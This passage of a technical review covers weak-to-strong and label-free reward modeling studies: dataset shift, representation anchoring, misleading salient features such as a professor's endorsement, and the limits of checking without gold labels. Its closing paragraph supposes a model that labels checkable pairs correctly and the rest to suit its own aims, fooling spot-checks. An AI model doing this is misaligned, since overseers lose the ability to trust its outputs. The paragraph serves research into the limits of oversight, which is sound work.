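| RAIL | 89.2% → 90.2% (91.1%) | 56% | 89.3% → 88.8% (92.0%) | −19% |

The Llama students gained only 1.7 to 3.1 points on the helpfulness datasets because their supervisors were already within 2.4 to 5.3 points of the ceiling. With gaps this narrow, even small gains produced PGRs of 32%, 99% and 73%, far above the figure of about 10% that OpenAI found. The gaps were probably narrow partly because developers had already trained these Llama models as assistants, while OpenAI started from base models.

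With Qwen, the gap was below one point on four of the six datasets, so PGR is useless there. Averaging the accuracies over all six datasets before calculating PGR gives steadier figures. The Llama students gained 2.6 of a possible 3.1 points, a PGR of 84%. The Qwen students lost 0.2 points when they could have gained 1.3. Plain training therefore worked well with Llama but not with Qwen, and the paper does not explain why.

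OpenAI's confidence loss again failed to help. The average gain was 1.4 points with Llama and about zero with Qwen. SEAM, in which the strong model writes a rationale and the weak model picks the label, did much worse. In both model families, its students scored 6.5 points below their supervisors on average.

### New data: most of the loss is not due to weak labels

In one of the largest losses on new data, the Llama student that Le and colleagues trained on weak labels from HelpSteer3 scored only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. The same model scored 72.6% when trained on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels, but just 61.0% when trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels. The change of dataset therefore accounts for nearly 12 points of the 18-point gap, and the weak labels for fewer than 7.

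This was an unusually bad case for weak labels. Le and colleagues made the same calculation for all 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and new test dataset. On average, a model trained on gold labels from the original dataset scored 5.22 points below one trained on the new dataset. Using weak labels with plain training lowered the score by another 1.15 points. Even perfect supervision on the original dataset would therefore leave more than 80% of the shortfall.

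The 5.22-point average loss with gold labels combines a loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness with one of 2.0 points for harmlessness, calculated from the published accuracies. The harmlessness loss is small partly because training on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels gives a low baseline. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test, a Llama model trained on that dataset's gold labels scored 89.3%, while one trained on RAIL's gold labels scored 96.5%. Perhaps PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels are noisier than its test labels. In any case, the low baseline makes the average loss look smaller than it is.

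Despite its title, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* found that with plain training, the students' average lead over their supervisors grew from 1.2 points on familiar data to 2.4 points on new data. Students were ahead in 22 of the 24 combinations, tied in one and behind by 0.04 points in the last. Their knowledge of preferences transferred poorly, but their lead grew because the small supervisors lost even more accuracy on new data.

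Weak labels could do more damage in practice than in this study, where the supervisors labeled only familiar kinds of data. A developer might well have to use supervisors on unfamiliar kinds, as Jeon and colleagues did when they used weak reward models trained on helpfulness to label pairs about harmlessness.

Second, the test could easily miss a length bias. Always picking the longer answer would score 56% to 59% on all three helpfulness datasets, and always picking the shorter one would beat chance on all three harmlessness datasets. Le and colleagues never tested a model trained on helpfulness on harmlessness data, or the reverse, so a student that had learned either rule could apply it to the new datasets and still score above chance.

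### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels pushes the strong model's internal features toward the habits of one dataset, and that the model loses more general features in the process. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model from before training and penalizes the student for moving away from it:

loss = weak-label loss + λ · D.

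To compute D, the algorithm runs both copies on each answer in a pair and averages the squared difference between their last-layer activations over the answer's tokens and the activations' dimensions. It then adds the two averages. With λ at 0.0001, the penalty is small enough that the student can still learn from the labels. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and is not needed afterward.

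The table shows averages over both model families, in percentage points.

| Training method | Gain over supervisor, familiar data | Gain over supervisor, new data | Loss on new data due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | −6.5 | 0.8 | 2.83 |
| Anchoring | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.23 |

Anchoring added about one point on both familiar and new data. This was enough to match gold labels on familiar data and to recover most of the points lost to weak labels on new data. It could do little to reduce the 5.22-point drop that remained even with gold labels.

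The paper reports that anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. That count overstates anchoring's consistency because it includes many results twice. The net transfer score equals the gain on new data whenever a student has not lost accuracy on familiar data. Anchoring won about 11 of the 24 comparisons that measured only accuracy on new data, and SEAM won 7.

Simpler ways to limit training also helped, though less than anchoring. Le and colleagues compared several on Llama students trained on HelpSteer3. On the two new helpfulness datasets, the average gain over the supervisor was 3.1 points with plain training, 5.0 with early stopping, 6.6 with a penalty on changes to the model's weights, and 8.1 with anchoring. The confidence loss gave an average gain of 7.9 points, but the student trained with it scored 2.1 points below the supervisor on HelpSteer3 itself.

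They had also used HelpSteer3 to choose λ, so the comparison somewhat favors anchoring. Of the three values they tried, the smallest worked best. An even smaller one might have done better, although λ = 0 is plain training.

Anchoring also helped when the reward models chose the best of four answers to prompts from UltraFeedback. After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored student picked the top answer 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the plain student and 25% for guessing. Anchoring improved accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across three training datasets. Le and colleagues did not train any assistants with these reward models.

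In one case, no setting of the anchor worked. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%. The model trained on gold labels scored only slightly higher than the student, at 58.4%. SEAM, the worst method overall, reached 67.6% in this case. Its labels come from the strong model applying general principles, so they may reflect less of what is specific to HelpSteer3.

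### When another feature is more salient than the truth

A weak supervisor at least learns the intended task from gold labels. Label-free methods rely on the model to pick out the right concept, and standard benchmarks make this easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built harder tests. They used Llama base models to judge whether statements were true, and compared three groups of methods:

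- prompting, including bootstrapping, which reuses the model's own predictions as examples
- label-free probes of the model's activations, including CCS
- easy-to-hard probes, trained on gold labels for an easier task, in this case comparing the sizes of numbers.

One test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K math problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers added a feature to one solution at random, so the feature gave no information about which solution was correct. In the most damaging version, the prompt included "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions.

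| Feature added to one solution | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| Endorsement by a professor | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra or altered punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that endorsement is the most salient of the three to a language model. This extends an earlier result by Farquhar and colleagues, whose probes predicted the opinion of a character named Alice. Even when the prompt described only Alice's general position and not her opinion of each item, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her answers on the texts that position affected.

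The model's mistake is understandable, because a professor's opinion is usually good evidence and nothing in the prompt shows that this professor is right only half the time. A few gold labels would show this, but label-free methods don't use any.

The same thing happened with naturally occurring features. In LIAR, a dataset of political statements, truth is uncorrelated with political leaning. All the methods tracked political leaning when the prompt was about whether statements were left-wing, but almost all of them still tracked it more closely than correctness when the prompt was about whether statements were factually correct. On comments from news sites, most methods identified toxic comments about as well as sexually explicit ones, or better, even when the prompt was about sexually explicit comments.

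These results undermine one of the main safeguards in label-free reward modeling, which is to specify the concept the model should use by claiming that a response is "more helpful and harmless." In the LIAR test, an equally clear instruction was not enough to make the model use the intended concept. The same failure might occur on a preference dataset in which tone or political slant stands out more than helpfulness.

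The experiments do not show how often this would happen with reward models. Canavan and colleagues tested judgments of truth, not preferences, and used only prompts and probes. They did not run ICM's search, although bootstrapping often produces labels about as accurate as the search does. They also did not finetune any models, but finetuning on labels that track the wrong feature would presumably teach that feature to the reward model.

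### Unbalanced training data

CCS requires a training set with both true and false claims because it subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations. If every claim is true, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word "Yes" or "No".

On GSM8K, CCS did become significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when they were all wrong, it did at least as well as with balanced data, which does not fit the argument above.

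The results were poor on a more realistic task, distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use these sequences, had a ROC AUC above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

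Balancing the data did not solve the problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary for Anthropic's blog, attributes the low scores on balanced data to salient features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences had similar average lengths, so length was a distraction rather than a useful clue.

If a preference dataset includes each pair in both orders, the claim "A is better" is true exactly half the time, so the labels are balanced. But the dataset can still contain too few pairs that would expose a shortcut, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

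*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines a related problem in weak-to-strong training, using image classifiers. In one of its datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. Only 5% of the pictures break this pattern, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background.

For a simplified linear model, they calculated how the share of such exceptions affects the error. In the case where supervisor and student represent the background in unrelated ways, the part of the error caused by the shortcut is proportional to

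- (test share − supervisor's training share)² for the supervisor
- (student's training share − supervisor's training share)² for the student.

Suppose exceptions make up 40% of the supervisor's training data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The supervisor's share differs from the test's by 0.1 and from the student's by 0.3. The squares of these gaps are 0.01 and 0.09, so the shortcut hurts the student nine times as much as the supervisor. If the shortcut is strong enough, the student ends up worse than its supervisor however much data the student gets.

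In the image experiments, giving the student more balanced data also reduced its gain over the supervisor when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data. Collecting a better mix of unlabeled examples can therefore be counterproductive if the supervisor was never trained on that mix.

Liu and colleagues partly repaired this by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. They used the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the student gives the weak label. This loss never exceeds 1/q, whereas the ordinary loss, −log p, grows without limit as the student becomes more confident that the weak label is wrong. The student was more accurate after retraining in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative improvements of 4% to 12% across the four datasets. They did not try the method on preference data.

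### Questions without a right answer

In many preference pairs, neither answer is clearly better, and a good reward model should give both similar scores. Canavan and colleagues tested how label-free methods handle such cases by mixing solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. Correct solutions should score high, wrong ones low, and opinions in between.

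They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ · Var(math scores) / Var(all scores),

where each kind of item makes up half of the mixture. If the model scores math and politics in exactly the same way, the result is 50%. If the two have the same average but the math scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores one of 0.25, it is 94%.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well. According to Canavan and colleagues, some methods scored low because they had learned to distinguish math from politics instead of true from false. Others treated opinions as facts, and bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

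As in ICM's test with poems about the sun, the labels could only follow the model's own standards. In a reward model, the result would be worse than a few wrong labels. Reinforcement learning would push the assistant toward one side of questions on which its developers may have wanted it to stay neutral. (The test itself is rather artificial, since real preference data seldom mixes two such different kinds of item.)

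### Why ensembles and easy labels helped only partly

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine up to 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. The probes were either random or based on the main directions along which paired activations differ. The algorithm added them one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples.

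An ensemble of the second type was the only method that judged the LIAR statements by factual correctness rather than political leaning. It did not help with the news comments, probably because voting favors whatever most of the probes have in common. If political leaning or toxicity affects many directions in the model's activations, the probes will agree about that feature, and the vote will strengthen it. Voting among weak supervisors fails in the same way when they share a bias.

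The second remedy was to add gold labels from the easy task. One version trained a single probe to satisfy the CCS objective on the hard data and to match the gold labels on the number comparisons. Another weighted the probes in an ensemble by their ROC AUC on the easy task, so that a probe scoring 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one scoring 0.6.

Easy labels can rule out only the features that give wrong answers on the easy task. Comparisons of two numbers contain no professors' endorsements or political leaning, so a probe could get every comparison right and still respond to these features when they appear. To exclude such a feature, the easy data would have to contain it and show that it is unreliable, so somebody would have to know about it in advance.

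Labels from a closer task can help much more. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a small network that uses a weak model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. They trained the network on gold labels from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions and kept only the weak labels it rated most likely to be correct. With a 1-billion-parameter weak model, a 13-billion-parameter student averaged 74.7% when trained on randomly selected weak labels, 80.9% on the labels the network selected and 81.2% on gold labels.

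The network became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test it on preference data. A developer could train such a network on one labeled preference dataset and use it to filter weak labels in another, but this may not work well, since Le and colleagues found that even gold preference labels transferred poorly between datasets.

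### Why a failure can go unnoticed

The researchers could detect these failures only because they had gold labels for the test data. A developer who needs label-free training because people can't judge the task would have none. The model's confidence and ICM's coherence score might also fail to reveal the problem. If bootstrapping marks every liberal answer as correct, its labels follow a simple rule, so the model would easily predict them from one another and be confident in them. The coherence score could then be high even though the labels have nothing to do with the truth.

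Testing against gold labels from the dataset used for training is not a reliable way to choose a model for new data either. When Le and colleagues trained Llama students on HelpSteer3, the plain student beat the one trained with the confidence loss by 3.8 points on HelpSteer3 but did 6.6 points worse than it on Anthropic Helpful.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a more general limit for weak-to-strong training with squared error and a linear student. In their example, each input has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. A supervisor labels each input 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z.

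| True value | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training the student hurts in the first case and helps in the second. The inputs, the weak labels and the student's predictions are identical in both, so analyzing them cannot show which case applies. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data, and finetuning a language model is not linear. But the problem does not depend on those details, because the same unlabeled data is compatible with more than one set of correct answers.

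A limited number of gold labels can show whether the student beats its supervisor. In Li and Cai's model, the number needed grows with the noise in the labels and with 1/margin², where the margin is the size of the difference between the two.

A similar calculation works for preference accuracy. Suppose a student and its supervisor disagree on 20% of pairs, and the student is 2.4 points more accurate, the average lead on new data in Le and colleagues' experiments. It would take about 1,400 gold-labeled pairs for that lead to be twice its standard error. Collecting that many labels is practical for ordinary chat, but perhaps not for tasks that take an expert hours to judge.

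A developer could check for misleading features without gold labels by adding a professor's endorsement to one randomly chosen answer in each pair, as Canavan and colleagues did, and counting how often the label changes. If many labels change to favor the endorsed answer, the method is tracking the wrong feature. This check can catch only features that somebody thinks to test, and a natural feature such as political slant is harder to add or remove without changing the answer in other ways.

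Neither Le and colleagues nor Canavan and colleagues studied a model that tries to mislead its developers. Their models failed because of prominent features in the data, so a random sample of gold-labeled pairs would give a fair estimate of the errors. A model that could recognize which pairs people could check might label those correctly and label the rest to suit its own aims. The sample would then make the reward model look better than it was.
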